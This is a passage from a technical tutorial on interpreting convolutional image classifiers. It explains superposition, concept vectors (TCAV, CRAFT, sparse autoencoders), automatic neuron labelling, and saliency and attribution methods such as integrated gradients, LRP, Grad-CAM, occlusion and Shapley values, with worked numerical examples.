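The leading explanation for why one unit responds to unrelated features is superposition. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes this as storing more features than there are units by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two units might represent a beak as (1, 0), a wheel as (0, 1) and fur as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to both beaks and fur. Because fur activates it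 less, the photographs that activate it most may all show beaks, and someone who looks only at those could mistake it for a unit that detects only beaks.

Network Dissection can miss that a unit responds to several concepts, because it keeps only the best-scoring concept for each unit, even when several pass the cut-off. Looking only at the images that activate a unit most causes the same problem. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) therefore samples examples at ten activation levels between zero and the maximum. An ad-hoc alternative is to train each filter from the start to respond to one concept.

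### Concepts as directions

If concepts are spread over several units, it makes sense to look for directions rather than single units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets the user choose the concept. TCAV works on a network that has already been trained, unlike a concept bottleneck model, which is an ad-hoc design that predicts named concepts before the label.

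To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The user runs both sets through the network, records the activations of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, $v_C$, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

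The next step is to measure how the logit changes when the activations move slightly in that direction. For an image *x*, layer activations $f_l(x)$ and the function $h_{l,k}$ that turns them into the logit of class *k*, this directional derivative is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

In the two-map network, the "bird" logit rises by 2 per unit increase in A1 and falls by 1 per unit increase in A2. If the vector for "striped" were (0.6, 0.8), the logit's derivative in that direction would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit.

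The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which the derivative is positive. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, values near 0 as a mostly negative one and values near 0.5 as neutral. The score depends only on the derivative's sign, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.4.

A high score can also be meaningless. Because the two-map head is linear, its derivative is the same for every image, so every direction not exactly perpendicular to the weights scores 1 or 0, even one learned from random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) also trains vectors to separate one random set from another, and accepts a concept only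 if its mean score differs from the mean score of these random vectors with a p-value below 0.01.

TCAV linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras in two versions of the Inception network. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons, although none of the networks' labels concerned gender. The significance test removed a misleading high score for "dotted" for zebras.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they could independently estimate how much the network relied on the picture or the caption. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then estimated each network's reliance by testing it on images without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture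 grew as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too.

The method depends heavily on the example photographs. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits. The vector captures whatever separates the examples from random photographs, which may include more than the user intended.

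### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extract concepts from the network's own activations. They take images that the network assigns to one class, including its mistakes, and cut them into crops. The pooled activations of the crops form a matrix *A* with one row per crop. CRAFT approximates this matrix as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

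$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^\top\|_F^2.$$

Each column of *W* is a direction that represents a concept, and each row of *U* records how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, if one concept is (2, 1) and another is (0, 3), a crop with activations (2, 4) contains one unit of each. The algorithm doesn't name the concepts, so people name each one by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. If those crops look too mixed, CRAFT repeats the factorisation on their activations from an earlier layer to find sub-concepts.

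To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the amounts in *U* by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network. The concept's total Sobol index is the share of the resulting variation in the output that involves that concept:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where *Y* is the output, $M_i$ the random multiplier for concept *i* and $M_{\sim i}$ all the others. If A1 and A2 were the concepts in the "bird" example, the logit would be $2M_1 - 0.5M_2$. A1's share would be 4/4.25, or 94%, and A2's would be 6%. The index doesn't show that A2 lowers the logit.

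In one CRAFT example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski trousers, both common in photographs of people shovelling. CRAFT can also use a saliency method such as Grad-CAM to show where in the image each concept occurs.

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. In a task with huskies and wolves, participants who had seen the explanations were right 91% to 97% of the time across three sessions, compared with 56% to 66% for those without explanations. The advantage was much smaller in a task with leaves. In a task with two species of fox, participants who had seen CRAFT explanations did worse than those without explanations, and no other method clearly helped either.

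A sparse autoencoder looks for a much larger set of concepts that covers all classes at once. This small additional network rewrites a layer's activations *x* as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where *b* is a constant, $d_i$ a learned direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ the amount of it present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total amount of features used, so only a few are active at a time.

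Gorton trained such autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1, a CNN that researchers had already studied unit by unit. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as the layers had units. Earlier work had found units that each detect curves in a particular orientation, but had found none for some orientations. The autoencoder found features for several of the missing orientations. It also split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton strengthened the penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, so the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder's settings. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse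 autoencoders* (2025), adds examples of superposition across layers but notes that a large-scale picture of the network is still missing.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) argues that an autoencoder only approximates the original network and does not help people understand individual units. It proposes splitting a polysemantic channel into several channels inside the network, where standard tools such as activation maximisation still work. *DUNE* (2026) does this without approximation error. It groups the images that excite a unit by which units in the previous layer contributed, then divides the incoming weights among subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original. If lipsticks and wild boars excite the same unit through different units in the previous layer, each can have its own subunit. The predictions stay the same, so the method remains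 post-hoc even though it rewrites the layer.

### Automatic names for units

A layer can have thousands of units or features, too many for people to name by hand. Network Dissection labels units from a fixed list of concepts, and researchers later tried to remove that limit. MILAN trained a captioning model on descriptions written by people, while CLIP-Dissect used CLIP, a network that matches images with text. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, in which one model describes the image regions that activate a unit and a language model summarises the descriptions. The method can also give a unit several labels, which for one ResNet-50 unit covered polka dots and metal textures, mostly in black and white.

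Newer systems test the concepts they propose. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of ImageNet classes and records how strongly the unit responds to each. A language model reads the scores and proposes a new concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's mean response becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that summarises the highest-scoring ones. For one unit, the method went from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which produced a stronger response.

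Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the labels by generating pictures of the named concept and measuring how reliably they excite the unit more than control images do. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. Over 100 units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE averaged 0.97 and CLIP-Dissect 0.87. This test suits LINE, which also chooses its labels by the unit's response to generated pictures. A second test measured how well the unit's activations matched each image's similarity to the label, as computed by a separate model. On this test, Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE on both networks trained on scenes.

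The choice of test matters because many common evaluation scores cannot distinguish a good name for a neuron from a bad one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, drastically changed the concept labels and found that these scores stayed the same.

Some systems let a language model plan its own experiments, but these can be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that using one of them, MAIA, to describe 100 ResNet-50 units cost about $65. At that rate, describing the 2,048 units of the final layer would cost about $1,300. *AnyBottle* (2026) instructs its language model to join several concepts with "OR" when a unit responds to more than one. This is more accurate than a single label, though a long list of alternatives does little to explain the unit.

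Features from sparse autoencoders can also be hard to name. In an example from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a feature scored 5 out of 10 on a patch of grass and 6 on a patch of cloudy sky. The network was processing bird photographs, so "background" would fit both patches, but so would many other descriptions.

### Do synthetic images help people?

Supporters of activation maximisation argue that a synthetic image isolates what causes a unit to respond, whereas a photograph also contains incidental details. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how useful the synthetic images are in practice. Ten participants saw reference images, either synthetic or photographic, that strongly or weakly excited a unit of InceptionV1. They then chose which of two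 new photographs excited the unit more, a task where guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

With synthetic images, participants were right 82% of the time. With photographs, which the researchers included as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. Photographs also did better than synthetic images in a second experiment with 23 people, which found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Synthetic images of units chosen for their interpretability were not significantly more helpful than those of units chosen at random.

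One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretation is mainly meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict ordinary behaviour, but the experiment did not test the claim that synthetic images isolate causes.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested with 323 crowd workers whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square of average colour covering a different region. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Without reference images, they were right about 60% of the time. Synthetic reference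 images raised this to about 67%, so they conveyed some causal information, but photographs helped just as much.

A larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network, and none of the newer networks had units easier to interpret than InceptionV1's. With photographs, people were right around 80% of the time when choosing between the images that excited a unit most and least. For two networks, people also chose between slightly less extreme images, and accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. People could recognise what excites a unit most but had a poor idea of how it responds to other images.

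### Can synthetic images be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, questioned whether synthetic images reflect how a network normally works. They showed that someone with access to a network can change what its synthetic images depict while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the mismatch extends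 to middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. A mismatch only in early layers might be harmless, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours or textures and still show the right object.

Activation maximisation finds only where a function is largest or smallest. If a unit's values range from 0 to 10, someone who always guesses 5 is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images at the two extremes cannot guarantee a smaller maximum error, because another network could share the same extremes and behave very differently in between. Such a guarantee requires strong extra knowledge about the function.

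The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that synthetic images help people predict which photographs activate a real unit very strongly or very weakly. Geirhos and colleagues consider synthetic images useful for exploration, but recommend combining them with dataset examples and not using them to confirm a hypothesis. They note that dataset examples can be manipulated too.

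### From a label to a cause

A high Network Dissection score for beaks means only that A1 tends to be active where beaks are, which would also be true of a unit that responds to the heads around them. The score doesn't establish that beaks cause A1 to respond or that A1's response affects the label, though calling A1 a "beak detector" suggests both.

Testing the first claim requires changing the image. Covering the beak, as in the experiment with grey squares, shows whether the response depends on that region. Zaigrajew and colleagues use an image-editing model to remove the named concept from a photograph and measure how much the unit's activation falls. However, the edit may also change something besides the beak.

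Testing the second claim requires intervening on the unit. Setting A1 to zero in the two-map network lowers the "bird" logit from 1.5 to −0.5, which shows that the prediction depends on A1, regardless of how A1 is labelled. In a deep network, the same intervention can produce combinations of activations that never occur with real photographs, so trying values other than zero is also useful. CRAFT intervenes similarly on directions by varying the amount of each concept. TCAV calculates the effect of a tiny change, which may differ from the effect of removing a concept altogether.

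The fact that a unit is easy to name is not evidence that it matters to the network. Borowski and colleagues cite work by Morcos and colleagues (2018) suggesting that easily understood units play a smaller role in a network than others. Until someone intervenes on a unit, its label describes only a correlation between its activity and something in the images.

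## Saliency maps: scoring the pixels behind one prediction

A saliency map scores the pixels of one image for their part in one prediction, whereas neuron analysis describes how a unit behaves over many images. The map can show sensitivity, which is how much the prediction score would change if a pixel changed slightly, or attribution, which is how much of the prediction score is due to that pixel. Montavon and colleagues explain that, for a car detector, sensitivity concerns what would make the image more or less of a car, while attribution concerns what makes it a car. The two are easy to confuse because both usually appear as the same sort of heatmap.

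### A function on which the two questions part

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. For example, *x* could be the amount of beak in a photograph, where any more than a certain amount makes no difference.

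At *x* = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is 0. This correctly measures sensitivity, because a small change to *x* would not affect the output, but it would be wrong as an attribution. The output is 1 at *x* = 2 and 0 at *x* = 0, and *x* is the only input, so it must account for the whole difference. The input used for comparison, here 0, is called the baseline. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes between the baseline and the input, assigns *x* a score of 1.

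Flat stretches like this are common in deep networks, so a feature that a network relies on heavily can have a gradient near zero.

### Gradient maps

The plain gradient map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A CNN is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class's logit $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. A colour pixel has three such values, one per colour channel *r*, and the map keeps the largest in absolute terms:

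$$M_{ij} = \max_r \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijr}} \right|.$$

The calculation takes one backward pass through the network. It uses the same procedure that computes weight adjustments in training, but continues it down to the pixels. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

In the two-map "bird" network, the head averages four cells per map and multiplies the means by 2 and −1. The gradient is therefore 2/4 = 0.5 for every cell of A1 and −1/4 = −0.25 for every cell of A2. Three of A1's cells are empty, yet they have the same gradient as the one that contains 4. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since a beak in any of those cells would raise the logit equally, but it does not show where the evidence is in this photograph.

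Multiplying each gradient by the cell's value gives an attribution. The top left cell of A1 gets 0.5 × 4 = 2, the bottom right cell of A2 gets −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, and the empty cells get 0. These attributions add up to the logit, 1.5. Montavon and colleagues show that gradient times input splits the output score exactly among the inputs in any ReLU network without added constants. The function *f* has added constants, and its product is 0 × 2 = 0, so the method fails again.

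Gradient maps of real photographs look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the photograph *n* times and averaging the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The same averaging works with other gradient-based methods. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), the sharpest maps came from noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. Noise of that size does little to solve the problem of flat stretches. If the inputs of *f* range from 0 to 2 and σ is 0.4, fewer than 1% of the noisy copies of *x* = 2 fall below 1, where the function slopes, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

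Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that averaging gradients with their signs gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. The smoother map therefore describes a slightly different function. A map made with absolute values is not the gradient of any blurred network. The noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range values and puts their share as high as 12.6%.

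Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by discarding negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, so only influences that raise the score reach the pixels. The maps show fine detail but depend little on the label. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical.

### Adding up slopes from a baseline

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, looks at the whole route from a baseline image *x′* to the photograph *x*. The score of pixel *i* is

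$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha,$$

where *F* is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. With a black baseline, one creates a series of images in which the photograph gradually fades in from black, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and multiplies by the difference between the pixel's final value and black. For *f*, the slope is 1 over the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

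The scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, because adding up a function's slope along a route gives its total change. Comparing the sum with this difference therefore checks the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 images along the route usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference, and they advise using more if the error is larger.

They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores concentrated on a few lesions and were positive around the edges and negative in the interior. The researchers take this pattern as a sign that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. A plain gradient map with its signs removed could not have shown this contrast.

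### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for CNNs, starts with the output score and moves backwards one layer at a time, without needing a series of images. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed into it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where as much flows out of each junction as flows in.

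The rules for dividing relevance vary. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives the common ε-rule as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of a unit in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit *j* in the layer above, and $z_j$ the total input of unit *j*. The small number ε, here 0.001, prevents division by zero. Another rule, the αβ-rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the relevance by α and shares it among the units that pushed the total up, then multiplies it by −β and shares that among the units that pushed it down, with α − β = 1.

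In the two-map network, A1 contributes 2 to the logit of 1.5 and A2 contributes −0.5. The rules divide the logit as follows.

| Rule | Relevance of A1 | Relevance of A2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, with ε close to 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1 and β = 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

All three totals are correct, so keeping the total constant does not determine how to divide it. Montavon and colleagues choose between the rules partly from experience. α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, while α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. Pooling layers also need a rule. When a layer keeps only the maximum of a window, Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to that value, but Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing it in proportion to the activations.

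LRP needs access to every layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that runs on the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch already records to compute gradients. A related method, DeepLIFT, passes back the difference between each unit's activation and its activation on a reference input, which serves as a baseline.

### Maps from the last convolutional layer

Class activation mapping (CAM) avoids the early layers altogether. Zhou and colleagues observed that a head with global average pooling gives the same logit if it takes the weighted sum before averaging. Taking the weighted sum first gives a score for each position:

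$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

For the two-map network, with weights of 2 and −1, the map is

$$2\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's mean is (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5, which is the logit. Zhou and colleagues pool by adding instead of averaging, so their maps sum to the logit. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph produces a soft-edged heatmap.

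CAM requires this particular head, so a network with dense layers has to be rebuilt and retrained first. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this requirement by taking the weights from gradients. For each feature map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over the map's *Z* cells, and then adds up the weighted maps and applies a ReLU:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

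The gradients in the two-map network are 0.5 and −0.25 in every cell, so these are also the weights. The result is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Grad-CAM's weights are a quarter of CAM's because each cell is one of four in the average. This difference disappears when software rescales the map for display. The ReLU does change the picture, by removing the evidence against "bird" in the bottom right corner. If the 2 in A2 were a 10, the logit would fall from 1.5 to −0.5, but the Grad-CAM map would be the same.

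Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to show only what supports the class, since they expect negative cells to belong to other objects. When they tested the method by drawing boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.7% to 75.0%. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but it is not evidence that the map accounts for the logit.

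Averaging the gradients can also lose information. If a logit rises by 1 for each unit of activation in a map's left cell and falls by 1 for each unit in its right cell, the average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the whole map zero weight even though both cells matter. HiResCAM, one of many variants that Sarpong and Commey describe, multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell before adding up the products. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight, which takes 2,048 passes for ResNet-50's last layer.

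Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they have the resolution of the last convolutional layer, which is 14 × 14 cells in VGG-16 and 7 × 7 in ResNet-50. A map can show that the network used the cat's body, but not whether it used the stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it by a guided backpropagation map, which adds finer detail to the regions Grad-CAM locates.

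### Covering regions, one at a time or in combination

Occlusion requires no access to the inside of the network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of the image after another and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The score of a patch *p* is

$$\phi_p = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered}).$$

Suppose covering a quarter of the photograph sets the corresponding cells of A1 and A2 to zero. Covering the top left quarter lowers the logit from 1.5 to −0.5, so that quarter's score is 2. Covering the bottom right quarter raises the logit from 1.5 to 2, so that quarter's score is −0.5.

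Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels balanced sharpness against smoothness. Moving a 35-pixel patch across a 224 × 224 image in steps of 8 pixels takes 24 × 24 = 576 passes through the network.

Occlusion measures the effect of a large change, so it works on *f*, where replacing 2 with 0 changes the output by 1. Its weakness is that it covers only one region at a time. If a photograph shows two birds and either is enough for a score of 1, covering one leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both birds an importance of 0. If the network needed both birds, covering either would reduce the score to 0, so occlusion would give each an importance of 1, for a total of 2, although the score was only 1.

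Shapley values solve this by considering every combination of regions. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to unify several explanation methods under the name SHAP. For a set of regions *F* and a function *v* that gives the score when only some regions are visible, region *i* receives

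$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the same as starting with everything hidden, uncovering the regions one by one, noting how much each adds to the score, and averaging over all possible orders. If either bird alone is enough, the first one uncovered adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. If both are necessary, only the second one uncovered adds 1, and each again averages 0.5.

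Exact Shapley values take an enormous amount of computation because *d* regions have $2^d$ combinations. That is about a million for 20 regions, and a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Practical versions group pixels into regions and sample some of the combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model to the scores of the sampled combinations, with weights chosen so that using all combinations would give the exact Shapley values. LIME, a proxy method, fits the same kind of model with different weights.

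We must also choose what a hidden region should contain. Lundberg and Lee define *v* as the average output over all the ways the hidden part could look, given the visible part. Since this is hard to compute, they allow the assumption that features are independent. But neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so under this assumption the calculation mixes the visible part of one image with unrelated pixels from others.

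### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could identify the best method. If covering the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the map may be wrong, or the covered image may be so unnatural that the network behaves strangely. They therefore proposed axioms that any attribution method should satisfy.

The sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The name is confusing because the plain gradient measures sensitivity in the everyday sense but violates the axiom, as it does for *f* at *x* = 2. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

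Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. It implies the sensitivity axiom, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the entire difference.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to have the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues test it with

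$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$
$$g(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. If $x_1$ is at least 1, the inner expressions match, and if it is smaller, both outputs are 0. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for *f* but 2 and −1 for *g*, and LRP's scores also differ between the two. DeepLIFT and LRP give different scores because they replace the gradient with a ratio of differences at each layer, and these ratios do not combine across layers as gradients do. Guided backpropagation has another fault here. It discards the negative signal on the way back, so it always gives $x_2$ a score of 0, even though raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

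| Method | Sensitivity axiom | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | No |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | No |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | No | Yes |
| LRP | Depends on the rule | No | Yes, if constants receive no share |
| Occlusion | Yes, if it fills in the baseline value | Yes | No |
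| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CAM and Grad-CAM fit this table poorly because they score the cells of an internal layer. Unlike Grad-CAM, CAM divides the whole logit among those cells.

How much weight the axioms should carry may depend on what a researcher wants to explain. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that without implementation invariance, scores may contain information about the architecture. That is undesirable for explaining how outputs depend on inputs. But a researcher who wants to know how this particular network computes its answer might accept it, since *f* and *g* compute the same answer in different ways.

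The axioms also don't single out one method. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their additive type that add up correctly, give nothing to missing features and never fall when a feature's contribution grows. Yet the two methods give different scores even for a simple function such as the minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the entire path. Shapley values give each input 0.5 because the output is 0 if either input stays at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

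### The baseline and other choices

Most of these methods require deciding what it means for a pixel to be absent. This choice affects even the example of *f*. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, integrated gradients gives *x* = 2 a score of 0, because *f* outputs 1 at both *x* = 1 and *x* = 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal of its own. For images, they recommend black, which gives cleaner saliency maps than random noise. However, the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so black pixels score zero even when the network relies on them heavily, as it might on a crow's black feathers.

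Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, each with a drawback. The average of all ImageNet images is a nearly uniform grey, so it has the same problem with grey pixels. A blurred copy of the photograph keeps its rough colours and shapes, so these count as present from the start. Expected gradients averages the result over many baselines drawn from the training images, but needs many more passes. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to the mean could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

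Two attributions for the same prediction can disagree and both be correct if they compare the input with different baselines. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the output equally between the two variables, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ has changed. If a heatmap is published without its baseline, readers can't tell which comparison it shows.

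The main choice in Grad-CAM is which layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 locate objects progressively worse, even though those layers have finer grids, because their units respond to local patterns rather than whole objects.

Occlusion replaces part of the image with other pixels. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes an original version that uses a grey square and a later one that uses random pixel values. Either can create an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to the replacement pixels themselves.

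### Occlusion without a filling

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, show that fillings can be badly misleading. They looked for the smallest set of pixels that was enough for a network to keep its original label while a filling covered the rest. For a photograph of an ibex, four different fillings each led to a set that the network still labelled "ibex" but that included no part of the animal. No filling was consistently best across networks and datasets.

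ConvAD hides a region by switching off activations inside the network instead of painting over pixels. The network receives the whole photograph and a mask that marks the hidden region. After each convolution, ConvAD calculates what fraction of each cell's inputs was visible. It sets a cell to zero unless this fraction exceeds a threshold, then passes the updated mask to the next layer. When the mask hides nothing, the network behaves exactly as it would without ConvAD. LayerMask, an earlier method of this kind, doesn't guarantee this. For the ibex, ConvAD found a set of pixels that did overlap the animal.

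Chanchal and colleagues tested three CNNs on 150 images from each of three datasets. They pasted each set of pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network kept the label. On average, ConvAD's sets did 30% to 40% better than those of other methods. This test favours a method that does not depend on a background colour, but an explanation should be independent of the background anyway. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, the network kept the label only about 20% of the time at the strictest setting.

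ConvAD still makes an arbitrary choice by filling hidden regions with zero, though after a ReLU, zero is at least the value a unit has when it detects nothing. At the edge of a hidden region, a filter covers both visible and hidden pixels, so some hidden information leaks through. With a mask made of many scattered pixels, this happens almost everywhere. Unlike ordinary occlusion, the method also needs access to the network's layers, and the current version works only on CNNs.

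### The methods side by side

In the table, a pass is one run through the network, forward from image to score or backward from score to image.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Passes | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How would a tiny change to each pixel affect the score? | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Single pixels |
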